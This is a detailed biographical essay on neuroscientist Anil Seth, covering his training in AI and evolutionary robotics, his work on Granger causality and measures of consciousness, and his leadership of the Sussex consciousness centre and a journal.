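# Anil Seth: education, research posts and leadership in consciousness science

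## Education at Cambridge and Sussex

Anil Seth is a British neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies how brains and bodies give rise to conscious experience. He doubts that artificial intelligence will be conscious, and his education bears on that doubt because his doctorate is in computer science and artificial intelligence. During his doctorate, he bred simulated creatures that foraged for food and saw how much clever-looking behaviour a very simple mechanism can produce.

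Consciousness here means any subjective experience. Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a bat but not for a table. In an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, he gave a simpler definition, that consciousness is what goes away under general anaesthesia and comes back afterwards. Consciousness does not require language or self-awareness. Nor does it require intelligence, which Seth defines roughly as achieving goals by flexible means. Some experiences do depend on intelligence, since sadness takes little thought but regret takes the ability to imagine having acted differently. Yet on these definitions an animal could do badly on every test of intelligence and still feel pain, while a machine could do well on all of them and feel nothing.

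Psychologists avoided consciousness for most of the twentieth century. In *From COGS to Consciousness*, a short memoir of his time at Sussex, Seth writes that it was central to psychology in the late nineteenth century until behaviourism pushed it out. Behaviourists wanted a science of what anyone can observe, such as how often a rat presses a lever, which excluded what the pressing feels like. The "cognitive revolution" of the mid-century made inner processes respectable again, but psychologists mostly left consciousness to philosophers.

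### Cambridge

Seth was born in Oxford and grew up in the Oxfordshire village of Letcombe Regis. He took his first degree at Cambridge in Natural Sciences, a course in which students begin with three or four sciences and specialise only in the third and final year. He began with physics and enjoyed relativity and quantum mechanics until the mathematics got hard. By then he also suspected that physics would not help him understand the mind. Molecular biology fascinated him for a while, but he ended up in experimental psychology. His old university homepage lists a First.

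Seth credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* with convincing him that there was exciting work to do on consciousness, and calls the book his "North Star". He remembers reading it at 17, when he had just started at Cambridge, but he can't have been 17 because he was born in June 1972 and the book came out in 1991. His blog, NeuroBanter, dates his Cambridge degree to 1994, so a three-year course would have begun in the autumn of 1991. That fits his memory of reading the book as a new undergraduate, though at 19.

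Seth's psychology teacher, Nicholas Mackintosh, taught him in a group of two or three. Seth describes him as a leading behaviourist, for whom consciousness was on the fringes of the discipline, and as a great mentor, who encouraged him to think critically about it while he learned the standard material on conditioning and animal learning. Seth returned to that material in his doctorate, where one of the main puzzles came from behaviourist laboratory research.

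Seth disliked the way the course joined mind to brain. Cognitive psychologists of the time drew diagrams in which, for example, an arrow led from a box for short-term memory to a box for long-term memory. Seth told the John Templeton Foundation that there are no boxes inside a brain, just a mess of neurons. He also objected to the almost total neglect of consciousness. *Microcognition* (1989), a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, gave him a way to pursue the first objection. It was about connectionism, the view that mental processes arise from networks of simple neuron-like units, without explicit rules applied to symbols. Clark had written part of the book at Sussex, and Seth went there to take a master's degree in Knowledge-Based Systems, which he finished in 1996.

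### The master's course

The course, in the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS), taught two rival accounts of how a mind might work. The older one was symbolic AI. Students wrote programs that played backgammon in PROLOG, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

Suppose the program has to decide whether to capture an opponent's lone piece. In the symbolic version, the programmer writes a rule to capture if the piece is within reach and the move leaves none of your own pieces exposed. Anyone can understand the strategy by reading the rule. A connectionist version represents the position as numbers. One input is 1 if the piece is within reach and 0 if not, and the other is 1 if capturing would leave a piece exposed and 0 if not. An artificial neuron multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by −0.6, adds the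 results, and triggers the capture if the total is above 0.5. A safe capture scores 0.8 and goes ahead, while a risky one scores 0.2 and doesn't. Both versions play identically, but the network contains no rule, only two weights, which training would have set by adjusting them slightly after each mistake. One can still work out how a network with two weights makes its decision, but in a network with thousands, no single weight means much by itself.

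Inman Harvey, a researcher at COGS, questioned how people used the word "representation". Symbolic AI depends on representation, in that an item in the program stands for something else, such as a piece on a board. Neuroscientists talk in the same way when they call a pattern of firing a representation of a face or a place. According to Seth, Harvey held that this is justified in far fewer cases than people assume, and that researchers should probably give up the word for a while. (Seth notes with amusement that George Miller, a founder of cognitive science, once said much the same about the word "consciousness".) Seth drew a lesson about method. If brains do represent things, that should be a conclusion of an account of how they work, and a theorist who assumes it at the start has explained nothing.

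### Breeding a robot

Connectionism also had a limitation, as most of its networks sorted patterns into categories, whereas animals move about and act. Some researchers at Sussex turned to dynamical systems theory, which treats brain, body and surroundings as one system whose parts continually affect each other. This approach uses no representations. Its mathematics is hard, which in practice seemed to confine it to simple cases, such as a cricket walking towards a sound.

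Evolutionary robotics, which Phil Husbands, Harvey and Dave Cliff pioneered at COGS, offered a way round the difficulty by breeding a robot's controller instead of designing it. Seth prefers to compare this with a farmer's breeding rather than with natural selection, which makes sense because someone decides beforehand what counts as a good robot.

Seth, in *The Ecology of Action Selection*, gives the full recipe for one simulated example. A two-wheeled agent lives in an arena with three items of grey food, three of black food and nine traps. It has a pair of sensors for each kind of object and two batteries, one per food. Each battery starts at 200 and loses a unit per time-step, and the matching food refills it. The agent dies if both batteries run out or if it hits a trap, and no life lasts longer than 800 steps. The breeding goes like this:

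1. Write the controller as a string of numbers. Here 83 whole numbers fix how strongly each sensor signal drives the wheels, and how far the battery levels alter that.
2. Make 100 random strings, build an agent from each, and let it loose. At every step it scores the sum of its two battery levels divided by 400, so a perfectly fed agent earns one point per step.
3. Pick a neighbourhood of nine strings and draw two parents from it, with the odds favouring high scorers.
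4. Make a child. Half the time the program splices the two parents together. It then gives each number a 4 per cent chance of shifting by up to five.
5. Put the child in the place of a weak member of the neighbourhood, and go back to step 3.

Each generation consists of a hundred rounds, and good agents appeared after about 200 generations. The early agents presumably ran into traps. Their descendants avoided traps and kept themselves fed, and seemed to decide what to do next. Every link from sensor to wheel is active all the time, and the apparent choices result from the links' combined effect. The controller has no list of actions and no component that chooses between them, which is why the paper on this design is titled *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection*.

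Artificial evolution can also shape a robot's sensors. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth describes a robot that Harvey, Husbands and Cliff evolved to tell triangles from squares. The task became trivial once evolution had adjusted the robot's sensors as well as its controller, even though it seems to require an internal representation of a triangle.

The score is an obvious weak point of the method. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation from the same master's course that Harvey supervised, Alastair Channon (1996) argued for dropping the score, on the grounds that nobody can specify what intelligence is. The problem matters less for foraging, because staying fed is a fair measure of success.

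Sussex was a good place for this work. Harvey and Husbands brought the European Conference on Artificial Life to Brighton in July 1997. By then, Seth had stayed on for a DPhil, Sussex's name for a PhD.

### The doctoral thesis

Husbands and Hilary Buxton supervised the thesis. *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment* (Seth, 2000) defends what Seth calls externalism, the attempt to understand what is inside an organism in terms of what is outside it. Behaviourist learning theory is externalist in this sense, so the thesis was closer to what Seth had studied under Mackintosh than his work with robots suggests.

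The argument depends on distinguishing behaviour, which is what an observer sees happening between an agent and its surroundings, from the mechanism inside the agent. People constantly confuse the two. Seth uses Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant follows one rule, turning right if there is a clump of sand on its left and left if there is one on its right, and its path is very intricate because the beach is. Konrad Lorenz's work on ducks provides a related example. An observer groups a mother duck's various interactions with her ducklings under "parenting", but Lorenz found that quite different stimuli trigger each one, so nothing inside the duck corresponds to that word.

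Seth asked why anything has complicated internal mechanisms if simple ones can produce complicated behaviour. His answer is that complicated mechanisms are an adaptation to variable surroundings. In one of his experiments, simulated robots had to find their way home. Controllers that evolved with reliable sensors relied on a single sense, while those that evolved with noisy sensors combined several. He also added noise at different points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better by cooperating, to see where it would favour strategies with longer memories. The kinds of noise that would do so could be predicted from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that only variety in an agent's responses can cancel out variety in its surroundings.

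The second half of the thesis applies this approach to biology through optimal foraging theory. Railsback (2022) describes that theory as combining two ideas, that evolved behaviour serves an animal's fitness and that a decision can be modelled as choosing the option that maximises some quantity. An orthodox theorist lists the animal's options, chooses the quantity (energy gained per minute, perhaps) and solves for the best option. Seth instead used artificial evolution to do the optimising and modelled the animal as a body with sensors moving through a space, so the theorist no longer has to list the options in advance. Seth (2000) concedes in *Unorthodox optimal foraging theory* that the approach has its own disadvantages.

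In this work, Seth found that surprisingly simple mechanisms can produce behaviours that researchers had thought might need complex ones. He also found that behaviour that looks irrational in a lone individual can make sense in a group.

Both apply to the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein discovered in 1961. When offered two sources of reward, many animals divide their responses in proportion to how much each source provides. If one lever yields three quarters of the food, the animal gives it about three quarters of its presses. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans among the species that do this. In many situations matching is a mistake, because the animal would get more food by sticking to the better source. In *Evolving behavioral choice*, Seth (1999) showed that matching can appear in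 evolved agents without a dedicated mechanism for choosing, at least in stable environments.

To test how foraging in a group affects the choice between foods, Seth evolved foragers controlled by a small neural network with five input units, five hidden units and two output units that drove the wheels. Black food always refilled the battery, while grey food did so with a probability of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0. Some populations evolved alone and others in groups of three. After 1,000 generations, he tested the best forager from each condition alone 1,000 times, placing it at equal distances from one grey item and one black item and recording which it visited first. Black was the better choice whenever grey could fail, but Seth (2001) reports in *Modeling group foraging* that models of this type supported his hypothesis that behaviour suited to a group can be suboptimal in an individual on its own.

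A formula in Seth's later write-up shows why. Each forager's intake is W = Q × F × 200 / Nᵐ, where F is the patch's share of the food, 200 is the total food, N is the number of foragers on the patch, Q is their efficiency, and m, between 0 and 1, measures how much they get in each other's way. Suppose m = 1 and 100 foragers share two patches, one with three quarters of the food and the other with one quarter. If 75 go to the rich patch and 25 to the poor one, each gets 2Q and none gains by moving. A forager could fit into that crowd by spending three quarters of its time on the rich patch, which is matching. For a forager on its own, the rich patch yields 150Q and the poor one 50Q. If it still divides its time the same way, it averages 125Q, a sixth less than it would get by staying on the rich patch, and an experimenter who tests one animal in a box sees only this loss.

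The explanation is neat but works only if foragers interfere with each other a good deal. With m at 0.3, the same sum puts 97 or 98 of the 100 on the rich patch, which is far from matching. Real animals tend to err the other way, favouring the better option less than the law predicts, and this formula can't produce that for any m up to 1. A rival account involves no group at all. Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, found in simulations that matching earns a high or near-optimal return after a single look at the options, so an animal might match simply because it is an efficient way to decide. Seth's models show that a history of foraging in company could be enough to produce the behaviour, but finding out whether it did so in pigeons would take experiments on pigeons.

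Clark, whose book had drawn Seth to Sussex, examined the thesis with Peter Todd. The thesis is dated 2000, and NeuroBanter and Seth's memoir give the same year, but *Anil K. Seth*, a publisher's biography from Bokförlaget Stolpe, gives 2001. The thesis date is safer, and 2001 may be the year the university conferred the degree.

Seth remembers the four years as great fun, but they took him far from the subject of Dennett's book. By his own account, his research had moved away from the brain, and his results were more useful to ecologists and roboticists than to anyone interested in conscious experience. He later found that the ideas gave him a distinctive way of looking at brains. In 2001 he moved to Southern California, one of the few places where scientists were working on consciousness, to join the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman.

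## The Neurosciences Institute and the return to Sussex

Seth worked at the Neurosciences Institute in La Jolla, a district of San Diego, from 2001 to 2006, first as a postdoctoral fellow and then as an associate fellow. Gerald Edelman had founded the institute and ran it. The scientists who lived in southern California help explain Seth's remark that it was one of the only places to study consciousness. Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, worked nearby at the Salk Institute. Since 1990, he and Christof Koch, of Caltech in Pasadena, had argued that neuroscientists should look for the particular brain activity that goes with conscious experience. Edelman wanted a complete biological theory of consciousness.

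Edelman had shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on the structure of antibodies. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance, and when an invader arrives, the cells whose antibodies happen to fit it multiply. Edelman came to think that brains work by a similar kind of selection, and Tavares (2026) dates the resulting theory, Neural Darwinism, to 1978. According to the theory, neurons connect with so much random variation during development that even identical twins end up with different wiring. Experience then strengthens the groups of neurons whose activity serves the animal well and weakens others. Areas of the brain also constantly exchange signals in both directions, which Edelman called reentry. He thought this was how the brain combines colour, shape and movement, processed in different areas, into one scene. In his theory, consciousness arises when reentry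 links the areas that deal with present perception to those that store what has been good or bad for the animal in the past.

Seth had just spent four years evolving robot controllers, so he was familiar with selection, though Edelman's kind takes place inside one brain during one lifetime. Critics objected that this isn't Darwinian because groups of neurons don't copy themselves, and Crick mocked the theory as "neural Edelmanism". The complaint is fair as far as the name goes, but a brain could still learn by strengthening some of its existing circuits. Without copying, however, Edelman could not simply assume that selection in the brain has the same power to build complexity as selection in evolution.

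### Explanatory correlates

At the institute, Seth began to look for what he calls explanatory correlates, brain processes that account for some general property of experience. If a brain scan shows that a certain region becomes active whenever people report seeing a face, that activity is a correlate of the experience. Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but it does not explain why the experience is the way it is.

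His main example starts from two such properties. Someone in a kitchen sees the kettle, hears it and smells the toast as parts of a single scene, and can't experience the left half of that scene separately from the right half. The scene also differs from every other scene the person has experienced or might have experienced. Seth reasons that the brain activity behind it should therefore be integrated, meaning that its parts affect each other, and differentiated, meaning that it can take a huge number of distinct forms.

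*Consciousness and complexity*, a review of this line of research, explains that researchers have to measure integration and variety together because either can easily occur without the other. During some seizures and in deep sleep, large areas of the brain fire in synchrony, which is a sort of integration, but the pattern varies little. Neurons that didn't interact would produce highly varied activity, but they wouldn't form a single system.

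The argument assumes that brain activity shares the structure of the experience it supports. That is plausible, but a unified experience might depend on less unified activity, just as a description of a round object doesn't have to be round. The approach also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem. Seth accepts this. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, that people make more progress by taking the properties of consciousness one by one than by attacking the hard problem directly. He hopes the mystery will then fade, as the mystery of life did when biologists explained how living things work, but he doesn't claim that it must.

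### Consciousness in other mammals

The same strategy offers a way to study animals that can't describe their experiences. Scientists normally decide whether a person was conscious of something by asking for a report, a test that is hard to extend to other animals. In 2005, Seth, Baars and David Edelman proposed using evidence from the brain in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*. When people are conscious, the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with it, show widespread, fairly fast, low-amplitude activity that changes with what the person is doing. Other mammals show it too, which Seth and colleagues took to suggest that consciousness is a major biological adaptation in mammals. They also listed more than a dozen other properties of human consciousness that researchers could look for in other species.

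This argument supports including mammals more strongly than it supports excluding anything else, because its criteria are based on human brains. An octopus has no cortex or thalamus, so it would fail some of them whether or not it feels anything.

### Granger causality

Testing whether brain activity is both integrated and differentiated requires a numerical measure. Seth based his on a method that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969 for data such as prices and interest rates. One signal "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both signals predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone.

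Take recordings of two neurons, X and Y. First fit an equation that predicts each value of Y from Y's own recent values, and calculate the variance of the errors, which measures how far off the predictions tend to be. Then fit a second equation that also uses X's recent values. The strength of the influence from X to Y is

F = ln(error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past).

If adding X cuts the variance from 1.0 to 0.8, F = ln 1.25, or about 0.22. If adding X doesn't reduce the variance, the ratio is 1 and F is 0. Extra terms nearly always improve the fit a little by chance, so the researcher also needs to test statistically whether the improvement is larger than that. Swapping X and Y gives the influence in the other direction, which can be quite different. If there is a third neuron, Z, the researcher includes its past in both equations. Otherwise, if Z drove X immediately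 and Y a moment later, X would look like a cause of Y.

Seth applied this to simulated brains in *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (2005). As in his doctorate, he used artificial evolution, this time to produce networks that moved a simulated head and eyes to keep a target in view. Networks that had to work in richer conditions had more causal links among their neurons and a stronger flow of influence from the senses to the muscles than networks with simple behaviour. The analysis could also predict the effects of damaging a network, which is some evidence that the links were not just statistical accidents.

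### Causal density

Causal density, the paper's measure of how many links there are, is the number of statistically significant links divided by the number of possible ones. With n neurons there are n(n − 1) possible links, since each neuron could influence every other. Three neurons, A, B and C, therefore have six possible links. If the links from A to B, B to A, B to C and C to A are significant, the causal density is 4/6, or about 0.67.

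If the three neurons are wholly independent, A's past doesn't help predict B's future, and the same is true of every other pair, so the density is 0/6. The density is also 0/6 if the neurons are perfectly synchronised. A's past then predicts B's future very well, but it is identical to B's own past, which is already in the equation, so adding it doesn't improve the prediction. A system scores highly only if its members do different things and also affect each other, which is the combination Seth was looking for.

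In practice, a system of independent elements will score slightly above zero. Twenty neurons have 380 possible links, and at the usual 5 per cent error rate about 19 would test positive by chance unless the researcher corrected for the number of tests. Counting links also gives barely detectable and powerful influences equal weight, so Seth devised a version that weights each link by its strength.

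Seth and Edelman tried Granger causality on Darwin X, a robot at the institute with a simulated hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in memory) that learned to navigate a room. Unlike with an animal, researchers could record every one of the robot's neurons. In *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, Seth and Edelman traced back from a given output to the interactions that had made a causal difference to it. They called these interactions the causal core. The cores were small compared with the activity around them, and they shrank as the robot learned. This is roughly what Neural Darwinism predicts, since it holds that experience selects a few pathways from a large and varied stock, though the institute had designed the robot on Edelman's principles.

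In 2006 Seth, Eugene Izhikevich, George Reeke and Edelman compared causal density with two older measures, neural complexity and Φ (phi). Neural complexity, which Edelman had developed with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, is high when each part of a system can take many states and those states make a difference to the rest. Φ comes from Tononi's integrated information theory. To calculate it, one divides the system in two, feeds random activity into each part in turn and measures how varied the other part's response is. One repeats this for every possible division, and Φ is the value at the weakest one. Tononi claimed that Φ is the amount of consciousness a system has, a much bolder claim than anyone made for causal density or neural complexity.

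The four authors tested that claim on a deliberately trivial network. Each neuron receives the same inputs, with weights of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The last weight is bigger than all the others combined, so the last neuron controls the whole network, and within two steps all the neurons permanently do the same thing. Yet the network's Φ in bits equals its number of neurons, so a million neurons would have a Φ of a million bits. Φ is this high because each combination of random inputs from the noise adds up to a different total, which counts as a rich response even though the network would never produce it on its own. If one records only whether each neuron's output is positive or negative, instead of its exact input, the network behaves identically but Φ can't exceed 2.

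This is a serious problem for a quantity that is supposed to be the amount of experience, since experience shouldn't depend on how a scientist writes down the variables. Tononi has revised Φ several times since, so the example counts against the 2004 version. Neural complexity and causal density also vary with the choice of variables, but Seth and his co-authors claimed only that they were useful indicators. They concluded that a satisfactory theory would probably need qualitative elements as well as numbers. Seth's own simulations also suggest this, because few people would call a network that steers a pair of simulated eyes conscious, however dense its causal links.

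### Back at Sussex

Seth returned to Sussex in 2006 as a lecturer in the Department of Informatics, which had replaced COGS. By March 2009, the website Conscious Robots listed him as a senior lecturer and a Leadership Fellow of the EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences. His homepage from about the end of 2011 lists him as a Reader, the British rank just below professor, and by then he was also co-directing the university's new centre for consciousness science. A later version of the homepage lists him as Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience. He used that title in *new MATLAB toolbox for Granger causality analysis*, which announced free software by him and the mathematician Lionel Barnett soon after they published a paper on it in a journal volume dated 2014. An online aggregator of career records dates his chair to October 2012, which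 fits these sources, but it is safer to say only that he became a professor between late 2011 and about the start of 2014.

Barnett and the physicist Adam Barrett became his main collaborators on causality. The original method related only single signals, but a brain region may have a dozen electrodes in it. In *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), Barrett, Barnett and Seth extended the method to influences between groups of signals.

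The word "causality" has been contentious throughout. Granger's method detects when one signal helps to predict another, and critics point out that this statistical relationship may not reflect any physical connection. An unrecorded neuron that drives both signals can produce the same result. Even when there is a connection, F doesn't measure its strength. Suppose that Y at each moment is half of X's previous value plus random noise with a variance of 1. If X fluctuates randomly with a variance of 1, F is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, as in the earlier example. If X's variance falls to 0.04, F drops to ln 1.01, about 0.01, though the connection hasn't changed.

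In a 2013 commentary, Barrett and Barnett accepted this but denied that it was a fault. The "half" in the example belongs to the mechanism, whereas F measures the mechanism's effect at the time, and a neuroscientist can reasonably want to know either. Four years later, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon criticised the method again, arguing that the estimates could be badly biased and that they failed to reveal a system's mechanism. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018), gave the same answer on mechanism. On bias, they generated 10,000 sets of data from one of the critics' own three-signal examples and estimated the influences from a single fitted equation instead of two separate ones. This technique already existed and avoids the problem. Barnett, Barrett and Seth seem to be right on both points, but the label still makes it easy to read more into the results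 than they show.

### Brain scans and anaesthesia

The difficulty is worse with functional MRI, the most common kind of brain scan, which detects changes in blood flow rather than the firing of neurons. Neurons influence each other within milliseconds, but blood flow takes several seconds to respond, and a typical scanner takes a picture only every second or two. The delay also varies across the brain. If blood flow responds after four seconds in region A and after six in region B, A's signal will rise first even if activity in B caused the activity in A.

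Seth, Barrett and Barnett replied in 2015 that the delay itself is less damaging than it looks. Granger causality depends on how much one signal improves the prediction of another, not on which peaks first, and in theory it survives the smearing that blood flow introduces. Slow sampling and noise do spoil it, so they hoped faster scanners would help. In *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013) had reached a cautiously positive result by simulating neurons, then blurring their signals, sampling them less often and adding noise. When the true influence between the neurons rose, the Granger causality measured from the simulated scans tended to rise too, although differing delays made this harder to detect. This supports comparing the same connection in two conditions, or in patients and healthy people, but gives much weaker support for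 inferring from one scan that one region influences another.

EEG, which records from electrodes on the scalp, avoids the problem of blood flow and allows a test of the original idea. Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2011), in *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level*, stated that a good measure should be high in alert wakefulness and low in dreamless sleep, coma and general anaesthesia. Barrett, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, then recorded people going under the anaesthetic propofol and examined the front and back of the cingulate cortex. In most participants, the influence between these two regions increased in both directions when they lost consciousness. Causal density describes a whole network, and two regions have only two possible links between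 them, so this result doesn't refute it. But the result rules out the simple idea that more causal influence means more consciousness, and it is awkward for causal density that the best-known test in people found an increase under anaesthesia, when the measure should be low.

In *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018), Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared causal density and five versions of integrated information on simulated networks of eight nodes. No two of the six measures agreed throughout, and only some behaved as a measure of combined integration and differentiation should.

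Granger causality is still widely used. *The research progress on effective connectivity in adolescent depression*, a review from February 2025, describes it as a common way to study connections between brain areas in psychiatric illness. Ten years after Seth's reply, the review lists slow blood flow among the method's weaknesses. In 2026 Tavares proposed using a closely related measure, transfer entropy, to put Tononi and Edelman's ideas into practice. Barnett, Barrett and Seth had proved in 2009 that transfer entropy is half of F for signals with a normal distribution, so an F of 0.22 is equivalent to a transfer of 0.11 units of information.

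It is still mostly impractical to calculate Φ for real brains. *Beyond mimicry*, a January 2026 paper, repeats that the computation required grows exponentially, which restricts Φ to fairly small networks. Eight nodes can be split in two in 127 ways, but the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* can be split in two in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Causal density would need 90,902 tests for the worm, which a computer can run, given enough data.

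Clinicians have made the most progress with a different measure, the Perturbational Complexity Index, which *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* treats as a test of integration and differentiation together. A researcher sends a magnetic pulse through the skull into the brain, records the resulting activity with EEG and calculates how far a computer can compress the recording. Activity that stays in one place compresses well, and so does activity that spreads everywhere in the same form. The index is high only when the activity spreads widely and differs from place to place. It can identify patients who are conscious but unable to respond.

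## Leading a research centre, a journal and an international programme

Soon after returning to Sussex in 2006, Seth began discussing new research directions for the university with Phil Husbands, his former doctoral supervisor, and the neuroscientist Mick O'Shea. About ten years earlier, Sussex had done well by bringing neuroscientists and roboticists together in one centre, and the three hoped to repeat this with another subject. Consciousness was a good candidate because many of their colleagues already worked on it or on related topics. Seth lists people in psychology, informatics and the life sciences, as well as Hugo Critchley, a psychiatrist at the new Brighton and Sussex Medical School. There was some enthusiasm for the idea, but at first nobody had a way to carry it out.

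### The Sussex centre

Michael Farthing, the vice-chancellor, was looking for new subjects to support and had connections with the Dr Mortimer and Theresa Sackler Foundation. After some negotiation, the foundation agreed to pay for a centre. The university described the grant only as substantial, but a student newspaper article, *Sussex fail to rule out further Sackler funding* (Wright, 2019), gives a reported figure of £4 million. The Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science opened on 21 April 2010, with Seth and Critchley as co-directors. Seth's memoir now uses the centre's later name when describing the opening, but the university's announcement that month, *New centre to unlock mysteries of the mind* (Hakner, 2010), uses the original name.

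Seth calls the centre the first of its kind in the world. This is true at most of how Sussex combined laboratory and clinical research, since the University of Arizona had had a Center for Consciousness Studies since the 1990s. In basic research, Sussex scientists developed theories and tested them with experiments and computer models. In clinical research, they studied psychiatric patients and people with brain injuries. Each kind of research was supposed to help the other. The centre's old website, *Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science*, gives the example of patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness. Their condition suggests that being awake is different from being aware, which is hard to see in healthy people because the two usually occur together.

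Seth and Critchley's main joint idea was interoceptive predictive coding. Interoception is the sense of the body's internal state, including the heartbeat. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and passes on only the errors. If the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats a minute and the signals indicate 100, it can reduce the error by revising its guess about the state of the body or by slowing the heart. Seth and Critchley proposed that a person's experience of their body is the brain's best guess about the causes of such signals.

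Keisuke Suzuki, a researcher at the centre, tested this with a version of the rubber hand illusion. In the original, an experimenter strokes a fake hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, and many people start to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Suzuki instead showed people a virtual copy of their own hand and used their heartbeat to change its appearance. The timing subtly affected whether they experienced the hand as part of their body. Sarah Garfinkel and Critchley found a related effect on vision, in which people's ability to notice an image depended on when in the heartbeat it appeared, mostly for images related to fear or another negative emotion. The University of Sussex's *Deciphering consciousness*, which describes both experiments, suggests that such work could help with anxiety.

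Both results fit the theory, since a brain that works out the state of its body from internal signals should be sensitive to their timing. But the results could also occur without prediction, if each heartbeat just briefly changes how well the brain processes frightening images.

The University of Sussex's anniversary article *A decade of consciousness science at Sussex* (2020) credits the centre's researchers with more than 400 papers in ten years, and counts ten doctoral students on the centre's own training programme, seven of whom had graduated. The university had counted 130 papers after three years, so the rate stayed at about 40 a year. These figures don't show how much of the research happened because of the centre, as many of its members already had jobs at Sussex and would have published anyway. The centre's equipment is clearer evidence of what it made possible. The foundation's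 money bought a system for sending magnetic pulses into the brain while recording with EEG, a combination that the Perturbational Complexity Index requires.

Other funders paid for much of the research. Critchley won more than £1.4 million from the European Research Council for clinical projects. According to the University of Sussex, Seth won €2.43 million in April 2021, roughly half the reported Sackler gift, for CONSCIOUS, a project on how conscious experiences depend on the brain. The grant paid for two postdoctoral and two doctoral posts advertised in the university's *2 postdoc and 3 PhD positions available at Sussex*. Seth also co-directed a separate doctoral programme, From Sensation and Perception to Awareness, with Leverhulme Trust funding.

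Seth chaired the 2012 annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), the field's learned society, which the centre hosted in Brighton. More than 500 people from over 30 countries came, the largest attendance in the meeting's sixteen years. Over 1,800 more attended an accompanying one-day public exhibition with talks and experiments. Seth served on the ASSC's board from 2014 to 2022.

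### A new name and a single director

The centre still had the Sackler name in a University of Sussex job advertisement that closed on 1 December 2021, but by August 2024 it had become the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. Sussex doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly, but the likely reason is the Sackler family's connection with opioids. The family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, and critics have long accused it of triggering the American opioid crisis. Purdue paid more than $600 million in 2007 over its misbranding of the drug, and three of its executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

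When the student newspaper asked in 2019 about further Sackler money, a university spokesperson said only that Sussex was monitoring the legal situation in the United States and regularly reviewed its philanthropic funding. Other British universities later dropped the Sackler name. The University of Oxford decided in May 2023 to remove it from buildings and staff positions. King's College London, which had taken money from the same foundation as Sussex, renamed its Sackler Institute, as reported in Roar News' *KCL Severs Ties with Billionaire Opioid Family*.

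Seth was still co-director in April 2020, but the University of Sussex's *Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science launch event*, a notice from August 2024, lists him as director. The launch, on 16 October 2024, marked the centre's selection as one of the university's twelve Centres of Excellence. Seth has four deputies, including Adam Barrett, his collaborator on Granger causality. The others are a psychologist, a philosopher and a psychiatrist. Critchley is no longer among the leaders. The centre now funds one doctoral studentship a year, according to the University of Sussex's *Our research*.

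### Neuroscience of Consciousness

Oxford University Press launched *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in 2015. Two earlier journals, *Psyche* (founded by Patrick Wilken and Kevin Korb) and *Consciousness and Cognition*, date from 1992, but neither was specifically about the biology of consciousness. Crick and Koch had complained in 1990 that most neuroscientists never mentioned the subject. By 2015 there was plenty of research on the brain and consciousness, and a dedicated journal would help to show that this was now a normal part of neuroscience.

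Seth became the journal's founding editor-in-chief in 2014, the year before its first papers appeared. His fellow editors were Biyu He of the US National Institutes of Health and Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. The journal became the ASSC's official one. The editors promised to make every paper free to read, and the publisher waived its charges to authors for at least the first year. The editors mainly wanted experiments on the brain, but would also take theoretical and philosophical papers with a clear bearing on biology. They especially emphasised psychiatric and neurological illness, as the Sussex centre did.

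They didn't impose a definition of consciousness, on the grounds that definitions, theories and experiments often develop together. Nor did they expect authors to explain why consciousness exists at all, pointing out that physicists have discovered a great deal about the universe without explaining why there is one. This is Seth's usual response to the hard problem. It works well for a question such as why one experience differs from another, but less well when a doctor wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is having any experience. Consciousness researchers often have to decide whether consciousness is present, a question physicists never face about the universe, and they can do so only by extending what they know about clear cases to doubtful ones.

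Seth stepped down from the editorship in 2024, as he states in *About me*, the biography on his website. Many other biographies, including CIFAR's profile, still list him as editor.

### The CIFAR programme

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, pays researchers from different disciplines and countries to meet regularly and discuss a question that none of them is likely to answer alone. In *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, Mann (2019) explains that each programme's fellows keep their university jobs and receive a stipend from CIFAR. It also pays for them to travel to two meetings a year, where they criticise each other's unfinished work. CIFAR's best-known success is a programme on neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton started in 2004. Hinton and two of the programme's fellows, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, later shared the Turing Award,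 computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for developing the kind of connectionist network that Seth had studied as a master's student.

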